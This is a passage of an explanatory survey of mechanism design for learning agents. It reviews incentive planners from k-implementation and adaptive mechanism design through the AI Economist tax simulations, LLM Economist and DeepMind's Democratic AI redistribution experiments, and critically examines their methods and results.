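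The promise moved the players to the worse of their two equilibria and halved their welfare. A promise of 2 to any player who chooses B against an A would have made B dominant, also for free. The method works for any equilibrium, good or bad, so an outsider can also use it to harm the players without spending anything.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out what such promises cost in general. Their outsider cannot fine anyone, forbid actions or change the rules. It can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the players do. A set of promises is a k-implementation of an outcome if players who avoid dominated actions will choose that outcome and the outsider then pays at most k. For an outcome z in a finite game, the lowest possible k is

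k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is its action in z, and z₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions. The bracket is what player i would gain by switching to xᵢ while the others stick to z. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the price is zero. The converse also holds: only equilibria are free.

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, because each player would gain 1 by defecting. To offset that gain for both players, the planner has to add rewards totaling 2 every time they play, which is as much as the two players together gain from cooperating.

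Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two agents and two service providers, one fast and one slow. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and sharing halves these payoffs. An outsider promises to pay agent 1 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 then takes the fast provider and agent 2 takes the slow one, so the outsider has decided which agent gets 6 and which gets 4 without paying anything.

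For the scheme to work, the players only have to avoid dominated actions, but the outsider must know the payoffs, see what everyone does, and have a reputation for paying. If the players have private information, free implementation is generally impossible.

Learners also make the promises more expensive, because they have to try actions before they can judge them. If each player in the example tries B 5 per cent of the time, the outsider pays 3 in 9.5 per cent of rounds, or 0.285 per round on average.

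### A planner that looks one learning step ahead

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built a planner that learns which incentives to set. It watches two learners play a social dilemma and can raise or lower each player's reward by up to 3.

They measure the greed and fear in each dilemma as the gain from defecting against a cooperator and against a defector. A game stops being a dilemma when both are negative. In all three of their games, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect:

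| | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chicken** | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Much like an LIO agent, the planner calculates how its incentives will change each player's next learning step. It then moves its own parameters in the direction

Σᵢ ηᵢ · (∂²Vᵢᵖ / ∂θₚ∂θᵢ) · (∂V / ∂θᵢ) − α · ∂‖Vᵖ‖ / ∂θₚ

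θᵢ is the parameter that sets player i's probability of cooperating, ηᵢ is player i's learning rate, and θₚ are the planner's parameters. Vᵢᵖ is the extra reward player i can expect from the planner, and V is the group's welfare. The second derivative measures how a change in the planner's rule would alter what player i learns, and ∂V/∂θᵢ measures how a change in θᵢ would affect welfare. The last term, with weight α, discourages large rewards and penalties, whose size is ‖Vᵖ‖.

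Baumann and colleagues set α to only 0.0002. As with LIO, the full cost of the rewards would outweigh their benefit after a single learning step. Each player starts with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating and learns at a rate of 0.01, so in the prisoner's dilemma one more unit of reward for cooperation costs 0.25 on average but raises welfare by about 0.0007.

#### Results with and without the planner

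The players learned over 4,000 rounds, with ten runs for each game. In a further test, the planner stopped after 4,000 rounds and the players went on alone for another 4,000. The table gives the final probability that both cooperate, followed by welfare:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No planner** | 0.004%, 2.02 | 3.7%, 5.44 | 0.004%, 2.00 |
| **With planner** | 98.7%, 5.98 | 99.0%, 6.00 | 99.1%, 5.96 |
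| **After the planner stops** | 0.48%, 2.60 | 53.8%, 5.73 | 99.6%, 5.99 |

Welfare counts only the game's own rewards, so the planner's penalties do not lower it. In Chicken, the planner had little room to improve welfare, because players left alone usually end up with one cooperating and one defecting, which already yields 5.5 of the possible 6.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection. The switch follows from the cost term. When players cooperate 25 per cent of the time, a reward of 1 for cooperating costs an average of 0.25 per player, while a penalty of 1 for defecting costs 0.75. When they cooperate 99 per cent of the time, the reward costs 0.99 and the penalty 0.01. The planner's spending therefore fell towards zero as defection became rare.

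This is possible because the planner can punish. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, an outsider that can only pay would have to give the two players 2 per round for as long as they cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma. A planner that threatens a penalty pays nothing while everyone complies, but it needs the authority to take reward away from players who never agreed to it.

In some games, the planner also has to keep running to sustain cooperation. Once it stopped, cooperation collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma but survived in the stag hunt, where mutual hunting is an equilibrium. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in that game, so it might have declined further in a longer test.

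#### Less money or less information

Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other, and one that estimated the effects of its incentives from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly. These figures are the probability of mutual cooperation and the average amount the planner handed out per round:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
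|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact calculation** | 98.7%, 0.77 | 99.0%, 0.41 | 99.1%, 0.45 |
| **Exact, redistribution only** | 91.4%, 0.61 | 98.9%, 0.31 | 69.2%, 0.19 |
| **Estimates from play** | 61.3%, 3.31 | 52.2%, 2.65 | 96.0%, 4.89 |

The 69.2 per cent has a standard deviation of 45.3, which is what seven runs near 99 per cent and three near zero would produce. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the stag hunt calls for making mutual hunting more attractive and mutual foraging less so, which redistribution cannot do. But redistribution could have solved the game. If the planner moved slightly more than 1 unit of reward from a lone forager to a lone hunter, hunting would be the better choice whatever the other player did. The failed runs therefore look like a failure of learning. Perhaps both players were foraging nearly all the time by the time the planner found this transfer, so it hardly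 ever applied.

Estimation worsened the results more than balancing the budget did. In the stag hunt, the estimating planner achieved cooperation but spent 4.89 per round, more than the combined 4 that the two players gain by switching from foraging to hunting.

Even this planner has access to the players' policies. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may want to hide their policies and propose that the planner infer them from observed actions, but they leave testing this to future work. Their planner brought about cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) later applied the method to a game in which two players move around collecting coins, with training runs of 250,000 episodes.

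### Estimating what the agents want

A planner that cannot look inside the agents may still be able to learn their preferences from how they respond to its offers. Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, studied a planner that does this while it sets the incentives. The agents choose quantities, such as hours of work, and each minimises a cost of the form

fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ φⱼ(x)

where x lists all the agents' choices. The planner knows the functions φⱼ but not the weights θᵢⱼ, which describe agent i's preferences. It also has a target: the choices it wants and the incentive it wants each agent to receive for them. Each round has four steps:

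1. The planner announces incentives.
2. The agents respond, and the planner observes their choices.
3. The planner compares these with what its current estimates predicted, and adjusts the estimates to reduce the error.
4. It sets new incentives that would produce the target if the estimates were right.

Suppose an agent cleans a river for x hours at a cost of θx²/2, and the planner pays w per hour. The agent does best by working w/θ hours. The planner wants 2 hours and guesses that θ is 1, so it offers 2 per hour. θ is actually 2, so the agent works only 1 hour. The planner concludes that the work is harder than it assumed and raises both its estimate of θ and its offer. Suppose it raises the estimate each round by a quarter of the hours worked times the pay error, which is the hourly pay it offered minus the hourly pay its estimate implies for those hours. The agent then works 1, 1.25,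 1.54, 1.82, 1.97 and 2.00 hours in successive rounds.

Ratliff and Fiez prove that the prediction error shrinks to zero if the planner's steps are small enough and the observations informative enough. With a standard choice of update rule, the estimates also converge to the true weights exponentially fast. This convergence requires every round to provide information about all of an agent's weights. If the planner observes only a single number each round, such as hours worked, that is possible only when there is one weight to learn.

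If each agent follows a simple updating rule based on past choices, the agents' behaviour converges to the target. If they instead play a Nash equilibrium in every round, the theorem guarantees only that the game has an equilibrium close to the target once the estimates are good. The game may have other equilibria, and the agents could settle on one of those.

This planner needs far less information than Baumann and colleagues' planner because it observes only the agents' choices. But it has to know the form of the agents' costs, and the proofs assume that agents respond to their current incentives. An agent that understood the procedure could work half an hour in the first round, appear to have a θ of 4, and receive a better offer.

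### Incentives in longer games

In a game like Cleanup, it is hard to fit agents' preferences to a known formula, because the planner sees a grid of coloured squares and the value of cleaning depends on what everyone does later. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces MetaGrad, a centralised version of LIO in which the planner uses a neural network. The network takes in the state of the world and all the agents' actions, and outputs a reward for each type of action. It learns in the same way as LIO's incentive function, but its objective is welfare minus what the planner spends.

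LIO requires at least some owners to equip their agents to reward others, while MetaGrad works with ordinary selfish learners as long as the planner can change their rewards.

In the Escape Room with five agents, two of whom have to pull the lever, the three that leave earn 30 in total. Each agent at the lever loses 1, and the planner must pay it slightly more than that, so the best score after subtracting the losses and payments is about 30 − 2 − 2 = 26. MetaGrad reached that score. It also reached the best score of about 40 with ten agents, five of whom had to pull the lever. In a version with two agents, it paid the one at the lever just over 1 through most of training and learned to pay the other nothing.

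Yang and colleagues compared this with a planner that was an ordinary reinforcement learner. That planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the planner's settings. Incentives affect welfare only in later episodes, so the planner could learn only if it happened to repeat an incentive just as the benefits of its earlier use arrived.

The ordinary planner also failed in Cleanup on a 7 by 7 map with two agents. The agents sometimes cleaned, then competed for the apples that grew. Under MetaGrad, one agent cleaned in return for added rewards while the other harvested, and welfare was much higher. The gap was smaller in a simulated economy with taxes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agents earning something under any tax rate. By contrast, an incentive below 1 changes nothing in the Escape Room, so a planner that starts too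 low gets no signal that a larger incentive would work.

MetaGrad also did better in the Escape Room than Baumann and colleagues' method, which became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues extended it to games with several steps. MetaGrad's success comes without a guarantee, however, because Yang and colleagues gave up proofs about equilibrium to work with more realistic games. MetaGrad also needs access to the agents' policy parameters and the gradients they learn from. The researchers suggest that the planner could instead train models to imitate the agents, as LIO's decentralised version does.

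### Steering learners with shrinking payments

A planner does not need access to the agents' policies if it knows the game and the agents learn reasonably well. Zhang, Farina and colleagues adapted the unpaid promise to such agents in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023, revised March 2026).

A learner's regret is what it would have earned by always playing the best single strategy in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many standard algorithms achieve this, with total regret that grows only like √T over T rounds. The planner needs an upper bound on the players' regret but does not need to know which algorithm they use.

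Zhang and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In a game with one move per player, the planner picks a pure-strategy equilibrium as its target and makes two promises to each player who plays its part in it:

- a small bonus α in every round;
- a further payment of 1 in any round in which somebody else departs from the target.

The payment of 1 covers whatever the player could lose because of the others, so playing the target is better than any other action by at least α. Each departure therefore adds at least α to a player's regret. If the regret is at most R, the player can depart about R/α times in all. With n players, the average payment to each is then roughly at most

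α + nR / (αT)

A larger bonus moves the players to the target sooner but costs more for as long as the game lasts. The best compromise is to set α proportional to the square root of R/T. If R grows like √T, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink like T to the power −1/4. Cutting the average payment to a tenth therefore requires 10,000 times as many rounds, and the total payment grows a thousandfold.

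No fixed fund is enough for every no-regret learner. Suppose the planner has a total budget F and wants two players to move from (A, A) to the better equilibrium (B, B). The players can wait for F² rounds, then keep choosing (A, A) whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current promises. When it isn't, they pick a combination of actions for which the planner owes more than 1/2. They can do this at most 2F times before the money runs out, and then they stay at (A, A) for good. Their regret remains within the limit throughout.

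This is a worst-case result. The players in Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt needed only temporary help, because their learning rule kept them hunting stag once they had started. The theorem shows that a planner cannot count on this if it knows only that the players are no-regret learners.

#### What the planner can see

In games with several moves, the planner may see only the moves that players make, and not what they would have done in situations that never arose. This slows it down considerably. The table gives the rate at which average payments and the distance from the target shrink:

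| | Target known in advance | Planner searches for the best equilibrium as it pays |
|---|---|---|
| **One move each, or full strategies visible** | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/6) |
| **Several moves, only actual play visible** | T^(−1/8) | Unsolved |

If the game has several moves, the search requires seeing the players' full strategies. If the planner sees only the moves actually played, it needs up to 100 million times as many rounds to cut the average payment to a tenth. The planner must also be able to make larger single payments the longer the game lasts.

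Zhang and colleagues show why with a stag hunt in which chance decides who moves and when. If everyone is hunting hare, the planner has to reward a player for switching to stag. Players also reach some of the points where it could do this when everyone hunts stag, so payments there would never stop. They reach the other points so rarely that only a very large payment would affect anyone's decision. For any fixed cap on payments, the planner fails in a game of this type with enough players.

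In the experiments, the planner needed to pay much less than the theory allows for. Zhang and colleagues had learners play several standard test games, including a small version of poker, after calculating the equilibrium with the highest welfare. In most cases, the planner brought the players to exactly that equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, with no single payment above 8 times the game's largest payoff. Because the settings in their proofs were too extreme to be practical, the researchers adjusted the bonus during play according to how far the players still were from the target.

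All of this assumes that the target is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma isn't one, so the payments that sustain it can never shrink to zero unless the planner can also impose penalties. Payments alone also can't steer players to some equilibria in which they randomise. To reach those, the planner has to privately recommend an action to each player and pay players for following the recommendations until they do so without payment.

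## The AI Economist, a planner that learns to tax

Most of the planners so far needed reward from outside the game. A government can instead tax what people earn and redistribute the revenue. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to do this in a simulated economy. The agents produce the most when nobody taxes them, so the economy is not a social dilemma. But without taxes their incomes are very unequal, and the planner has to reduce the inequality without discouraging too much work.

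### Four workers and a market

The agents live on a grid that water divides into four quadrants, with wood and stone in different places. They can collect these materials, trade them for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on the agent's skill.

Without taxes, the agents learned to specialise. The two least skilled collected materials and sold them, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. The agent that earned 16.5 coins per house also built a few early on, then switched to collecting and selling materials.

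An episode has ten tax periods of 100 steps each. At the start of each period, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and all agents face the same rates. The brackets copy those of the US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. Under the 2018 US rates, an agent that earned 50 coins in a period would pay 10 per cent on the first 9.7 coins, 12 per cent on the next 29.8 and 22 per cent on the last 10.5, or about 6.9 coins in total. At the end of the period, the four agents share the revenue equally, so the scheme is budget-balanced.

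The planner sees the agents' coins, materials and trades, but not their skill or how hard they work.

### What the agents and the planner maximise

Each agent maximises

(C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it has after tax, L is its total effort, and η sets how quickly additional coins lose value as the agent gets richer. In a later paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) set η to 0.23. One more coin then adds about 0.35 to the utility of an agent with 100 coins, but only 0.20 to that of an agent with 1,000.

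High taxes can therefore stop an agent from working. Suppose an agent with 1,000 coins can earn 20 more by building a house. The coins add about 4.1 to its utility and the effort of building subtracts 2.1, so it builds. With a tax of 80 per cent, it keeps 4 coins and gets another 4 back as its quarter of the revenue. These 8 coins add only 1.6, so it stops building.

The planner in the 2020 experiments maximises equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. For N agents, equality is

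1 − (sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents) / ((N − 1) × total coins)

This is 1 if all agents have the same number of coins and 0 if one agent has them all. Here is an invented example with four agents:

| | Coins after tax | Productivity | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 100, 100, 200, 600 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 467 |
| **Moderate tax** | 150, 150, 200, 400 | 900 | 0.70 | 633 |
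| **Everything shared equally** | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 1.00 | 400 |

The moderate tax has the highest product, although it reduces output by a tenth. Zheng and colleagues found that complete redistribution also did poorly in their economy because the agents produced so little.

### Training the two levels together

The planner and the agents learn at the same time, so each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. An untrained planner sets tax rates at random, and some are so high that agents lose reward by doing work that would be worthwhile under sensible taxes. If the agents stopped working, there would be hardly any income at any tax rate, and the planner could not learn which rates encourage work.

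Zheng and colleagues reduced this instability in three ways. They first trained the agents without taxes, so that the agents learned to earn income before the planner began setting rates. They then introduced taxes with rates capped at 10 per cent and gradually raised the cap to 100 per cent. They also used entropy regularisation, which rewards the planner for varying its choices, so that it does not settle on a tax schedule too early.

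The 2021 version also introduced the penalty for effort gradually, because most actions take effort and few earn coins, so untrained agents may otherwise learn to do nothing. The planner's bonus for varying its choices was especially large at first, so the agents practised under many different tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

The agents see the current tax rates. Once they have learned to respond to many schedules, they can react to a new one immediately, and the planner observes the effect in the same episode. This may explain why the planner can be an ordinary reinforcement learner, a type that nearly always failed in Yang and colleagues' Escape Room.

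### The Saez formula

The strongest competitor in the 2020 experiments was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate, the rate on one more coin of income, for someone who earns z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) · e(z))

- G(z) is the value that society places on an additional coin for people who earn more than z, relative to its value for the average person.
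- α(z) is z times the density of people who earn about z, divided by the share of people who earn more.
- e(z) is the elasticity of income: the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of an additional coin rises by 1 per cent.

If the rate at z rises slightly, everyone who earns more than z pays more tax, and the whole population shares the revenue. This is a gain if G is below 1. But people who earn about z work less, so the government loses the tax on the income they no longer earn. At the best rate, the gain and the loss from a further small increase are equal.

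Suppose G is 0.4 and α is 2. With an elasticity of 0.3, the best rate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6), or 50 per cent. With an elasticity of 3, it is about 9 per cent. The formula therefore needs an accurate estimate of how people respond to taxes. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates. They set the value of a coin to each agent in inverse proportion to its income.

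### Results in the simulation

Equality times productivity was 16 per cent higher under the learned taxes than under the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower, which implies that their product was about 31 per cent higher. The planner achieved these results even though agents learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income between periods.

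Part of the advantage over Saez came from trade. Under the Saez taxes, the most skilled builder collected more materials itself and bought less from the others. This reduced both output and the income of the agents that sold materials.

The 2021 version traced this effect to a single bracket. When the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rose, the best builder bought fewer materials, and both their price and the volume of trade fell. The two least skilled agents earned less as a result, although they never earned enough to pay that rate. The Saez formula leaves out this effect because it assumes one person's response to taxes does not change what others earn.

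Zheng and colleagues also tested the planner in an economy where the Saez formula gives the best tax rates. Each of its 100 agents chooses only how many hours to work. Nobody trades, and one agent's choice does not affect another's best choice. The planner learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula and achieved about the same welfare. Both did much better than the US rates or no taxes.

In the larger world with trade, they tested two objectives: equality times productivity, and the average of the agents' utilities with more weight on poorer agents. The learned taxes improved on Saez by these amounts:

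| | Weighted utility | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Four agents** | 8% | 12% |
| **Ten agents** | 2% | 8.6% |

The AI Economist also includes tests on four maps where only some of the ten agents could reach the wood. The learned taxes had the highest average score on every map, although in one case their lead over the US rates on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

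With four agents, the learned tax rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these rates. The lack of an explanation would be a serious drawback for a government that had to defend them.

### Tests with people

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also ran the game with paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Groups of four played five-minute games under a learned schedule, the Saez rates, the US rates and no taxes, in random order. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

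The researchers had to simplify the game. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they made building the only action that required effort. People also earned less than the trained agents, so the researchers cut the tax bracket thresholds to a third of their original values, without retraining the planner.

In the first batch of 51 games, the learned schedule scored significantly higher on equality times productivity than no taxes did, but only about as high as the Saez schedule. In the second batch of 60 games, it beat all three alternatives on utility weighted towards poorer players.

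These tests do not show whether the 16 per cent lead over Saez would carry over to people. Zheng and colleagues tested a schedule that they describe as merely competitive with Saez in simulation. They chose it from models trained with a smaller bonus for variety, because models trained with a larger one transferred poorly. The game also had no trade, so it lacked one source of the planner's advantage. People behaved differently from the agents, often blocking others from reaching materials or trapping them in corners.

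### How much depends on the design

The planner's objective is a choice by its designers, and the product of equality and productivity is a stranger choice than it looks. With four agents, it equals

2 × (coins of the poorest) + 4/3 × (coins of the second poorest) + 2/3 × (coins of the second richest)

The planner's objective gives no weight to the richest agent's coins, so they help only if the planner taxes them and gives them to others. The objective also ignores effort, so the planner scores higher when agents work harder, even if the extra work leaves them worse off.

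Zheng and colleagues respond that their method works with any objective, and the weighted utility they tested in 2021 does include effort. With ten agents, the planner learned different tax schedules for the two objectives. This flexibility is useful, but somebody still has to decide whose gains count before the planner can start learning.

A second objection is that all the agents share one neural network. This speeds up training because each agent benefits from what the others learn. Zheng and colleagues argue that the agents still behave differently because they have different skills and see different surroundings, and the division of labour supports this. But the agents have the same utility function, whereas real taxpayers differ in how much they value money and how they respond to taxes. The experiments do not test whether the planner could handle those differences.

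The economy is also tiny. With four agents, each gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so a 40 per cent rate effectively takes only 30 per cent. The Saez formula assumes a population so large that this refund is negligible. With ten agents the refund is smaller, and the planner's lead over the Saez formula was smaller too. Two group sizes, tested on maps of different sizes, are not enough to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect the same lead in a country of millions.

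This mismatch is part of a wider complaint that Saez derived his formula for an economy in which people make a single decision and do not affect one another. Zheng and colleagues accept that the formula does not fit their simulated economy, and see this as a reason to learn taxes by simulation. To give the formula a better chance, in 2021 they also tried many elasticities and kept the one that produced the highest welfare. With four agents, the best value was about 3, while a standard regression gave 0.87.

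Even with this adjustment, the formula used the same elasticity at every income and was designed to maximize weighted utility rather than equality times productivity. A direct search for the best seven fixed tax rates would have been a stronger baseline, and would also have shown how much the planner gains by changing the rates between periods.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive". He points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the measure of welfare and on the assumption that agents can respond only in ways the simulation allows. Real taxpayers can, for example, emigrate or hide income. He adds that nobody has proved the training converges, and that the work does not specify which equilibrium the planner and the agents should reach. It also leaves open whether training from other starting points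 would lead to different taxes.

Researchers have since simulated larger economies. Rawat reports that Mi and colleagues trained a tax planner with 1,000 households in 2025, and that output per person was four times as high as under the Saez formula and nineteen times as high as under the US rates. Gains this large reflect the simulation more than the taxes, since no plausible change in US tax rates would multiply output by nineteen. The Saez formula is also not designed to maximise output.

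### A planner that reads and writes

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the agents and the planner with language models. In the main experiments, 100 workers run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Each has a skill level drawn from US census data and a short biography. One biography, for example, describes an entrepreneur who considers high taxes a punishment for success. Workers do not trade with each other. Each chooses its weekly hours and earns an income equal to those hours times its skill.

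The planner is also a language model, and its network does not change during the experiment. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax rates so far. Welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income. The planner can raise or lower each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points a year. The prompt first encourages it to try different rates, then to settle on those that worked best.

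The planner did better when workers had more time to adapt. With tax years of 8 steps, it reached 62 per cent of the best known welfare, compared with 90 per cent for years of 128 steps. Years longer than 128 steps brought no further improvement.

The instructions also affected the planner's performance. In one test, it reached 85 per cent of the best welfare with the full prompt, 78 per cent without the instruction to explore, and 63 per cent without the instruction to settle on what worked. In a separate comparison, Llama reached 90 per cent and GPT-4o 98 per cent.

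#### Comparison with Saez

In the main test, with seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US rates, while a schedule that Karten and colleagues label Saez raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule also did better in a second test with three brackets. Karten and colleagues nevertheless claim an improvement over Saez in their abstract.

The Saez label is misleading in the main test. The researchers could not estimate a single elasticity there, so they took the language model's schedule, tried small changes to the rates and kept the best result. The test therefore shows that a simple search could improve the planner's schedule by about 11 per cent, but not how well the search would have done without starting from that schedule.

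The gain of 93 per cent over the US rates may also have little to do with work or income. In the main test, each worker is a small language model playing a role such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. Its responses include whether it is satisfied with the tax system, and dissatisfaction can halve its utility. A worker that switched from dissatisfied to satisfied could therefore double its utility without earning or receiving more money. The planner may have succeeded largely by finding taxes that produce satisfied responses from the model.

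#### Elections

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect a planner every tax year, after the candidates published their proposed tax rates and their reasoning. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third had about 25 per cent less utility than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a good tax schedule won and drifted when a poor one did.

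The researchers conclude that elections can improve on fixed taxes when workers want different things. However, they did only one run with each group size, and in the larger group the gains lasted only until the next planner reset the rates. Voting clearly changed who set the taxes and, in the group of three, who benefited from them, but showing a lasting improvement in welfare would take more runs.

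## Redistribution rules trained on human players and their votes

Zheng and colleagues chose what their tax planner should maximise themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained a planner to win the votes of the people it affects. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

In the game, four players receive coins in every round and choose how many to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60 per cent. One player always gets 10 coins. The other three each get the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. The planner has no money of its own and only decides how to divide the fund.

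### Three ways to divide the fund

Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with three standard ones:

- **Equal shares.** Everyone gets a quarter of the fund.
- **Proportional shares.** Players get shares in proportion to the coins they contributed.
- **Relative shares.** Players get shares in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 4 coins out of 4 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10.

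The paper calls these rules strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and gives 8. The others have 4 each; two of them give everything and one gives a single coin. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the players end the round with these totals, including the coins they kept:

| | Richest player | Each full contributor | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
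| **Equal shares** | 8.8 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| **Proportional shares** | 14.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| **Relative shares** | 9.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |

With equal shares, the free-rider does best. Proportional shares remove the dilemma, because players get back 1.6 coins for every coin they contribute, but the richest player stays far ahead. Relative shares nearly close that gap, but the richest player would do better by contributing nothing and keeping its 10 coins.

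In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose under proportional shares. Under relative shares, poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat.

### From recorded games to a learned rule

The researchers built their rule in four steps:

1. **Collect human play.** They recorded games under various rules and endowments, with about 4,000 participants.
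2. **Train simulated players.** Neural networks learned to predict a person's next contribution from what everyone had contributed and received so far. A separate formula predicted votes.
3. **Optimise the rule.** Another network learned to divide the fund so as to win as many simulated votes as possible against relative shares, which had won a tournament among the standard rules and mixtures of them.
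4. **Test it on new people.** The new games then served as further training data, and the cycle began again.

The voting formula gives the probability that a player prefers rule A to rule B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

R_A is the total the player receives from the fund under rule A, divided by its endowment per round. A player with 4 coins a round who gets 4 more over the whole game under rule A has an 80 per cent probability of voting for it. The richest player has to get 10 more to be as likely to do so. The planner could therefore win votes with fewer coins by paying poorer players. The assumption that votes depend on payouts relative to endowment came from pilot games, in which this measure predicted votes best. In the later tests, the absolute number of coins also predicted votes against two of the standard rules.

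The learned rule has no simple formula. The network computes the four players' shares from the endowments and contributions in the current round only. The resulting rule resembles relative shares, except that players get almost nothing back unless they contribute about half of their coins. This punishes free-riding without reducing the total payoff. In the example, the free-rider would end up with little more than the 3 coins it kept, and the other three would divide nearly all of the 27.2.

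### How people voted

New groups of four first played ten practice rounds with equal shares. They then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted between the two. A lottery picked the rule for four final rounds, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

In a further test, the rival was a rule that the researchers had trained in the same way but without human data. Its simulated players simply adjusted their contributions towards whatever would have paid them more. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues list the votes for each endowment, which give these percentages for the learned rule:

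| Coins of each poorer player | Against equal shares | Against proportional shares | Against relative shares | Against the rule trained without human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 57 | 62 | 44 | 55 |
| **4** | 70 | 67 | 52 | 51 |
| **6** | 63 | 58 | 58 | 67 |
| **8** | 69 | 58 | 51 | 64 |
| **10 (all equal)** | 71 | 60 | 65 | 48 |
| **All votes** | 66 | 61 | 54 | 57 |
| **Number of votes** | 776 | 740 | 1,768 | 736 |

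(The paper gives 1,744 votes and a share of 54.5 per cent against relative shares, but only 1,768 fits its total number of participants.)

The learned rule clearly beat equal and proportional shares. Its lead over relative shares came almost entirely from groups with equal endowments, where relative and proportional shares are the same. In groups with unequal endowments, the learned rule won 711 of 1,396 votes against relative shares, or 51 per cent, and it lost when the poorer players had only 2 coins each. Koster and colleagues combined the votes from the 2-coin and 4-coin groups and found no reliable difference between the two rules. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that players prefer the learned rule to relative shares when endowments are unequal.

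The rule trained without human data paid mainly the three poorer players, who have most of the votes. It still lost the vote, because the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone's returns fell. When players had equal endowments, it did about as well as the rule trained on human data. This suggests that human data helps a planner most when players start with unequal endowments, although the comparison covers only one simple kind of selfish player.

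*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the same researchers, warns that conclusions from simulated economies are only as good as the underlying model. In this study, the simulated voters picked the right winner in 14 of the 15 comparisons with the standard rules, but they were less good at predicting margins. Against relative shares, they gave the learned rule between 51 and 52 per cent of the vote at every endowment, while its real share ranged from 44 to 65 per cent.

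#### Human referees

Koster and colleagues also asked whether people could design an equally popular rule. They trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In groups where the poorer players had 4 coins each, the learned rule won 62.4 per cent of the votes against these human referees. The referees were less willing to give the richest player a low payout, and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

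The players did not know which referee was human. The researchers also slowed the learned rule so that players would not prefer it merely because faster rounds meant more pay per hour. But the human referees had practised for only 35 rounds, while the network had trained on about 5 million simulated games. Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment, but that experience did not include this game's voters, whose responses the network had learned to predict.

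### A resource that can run out

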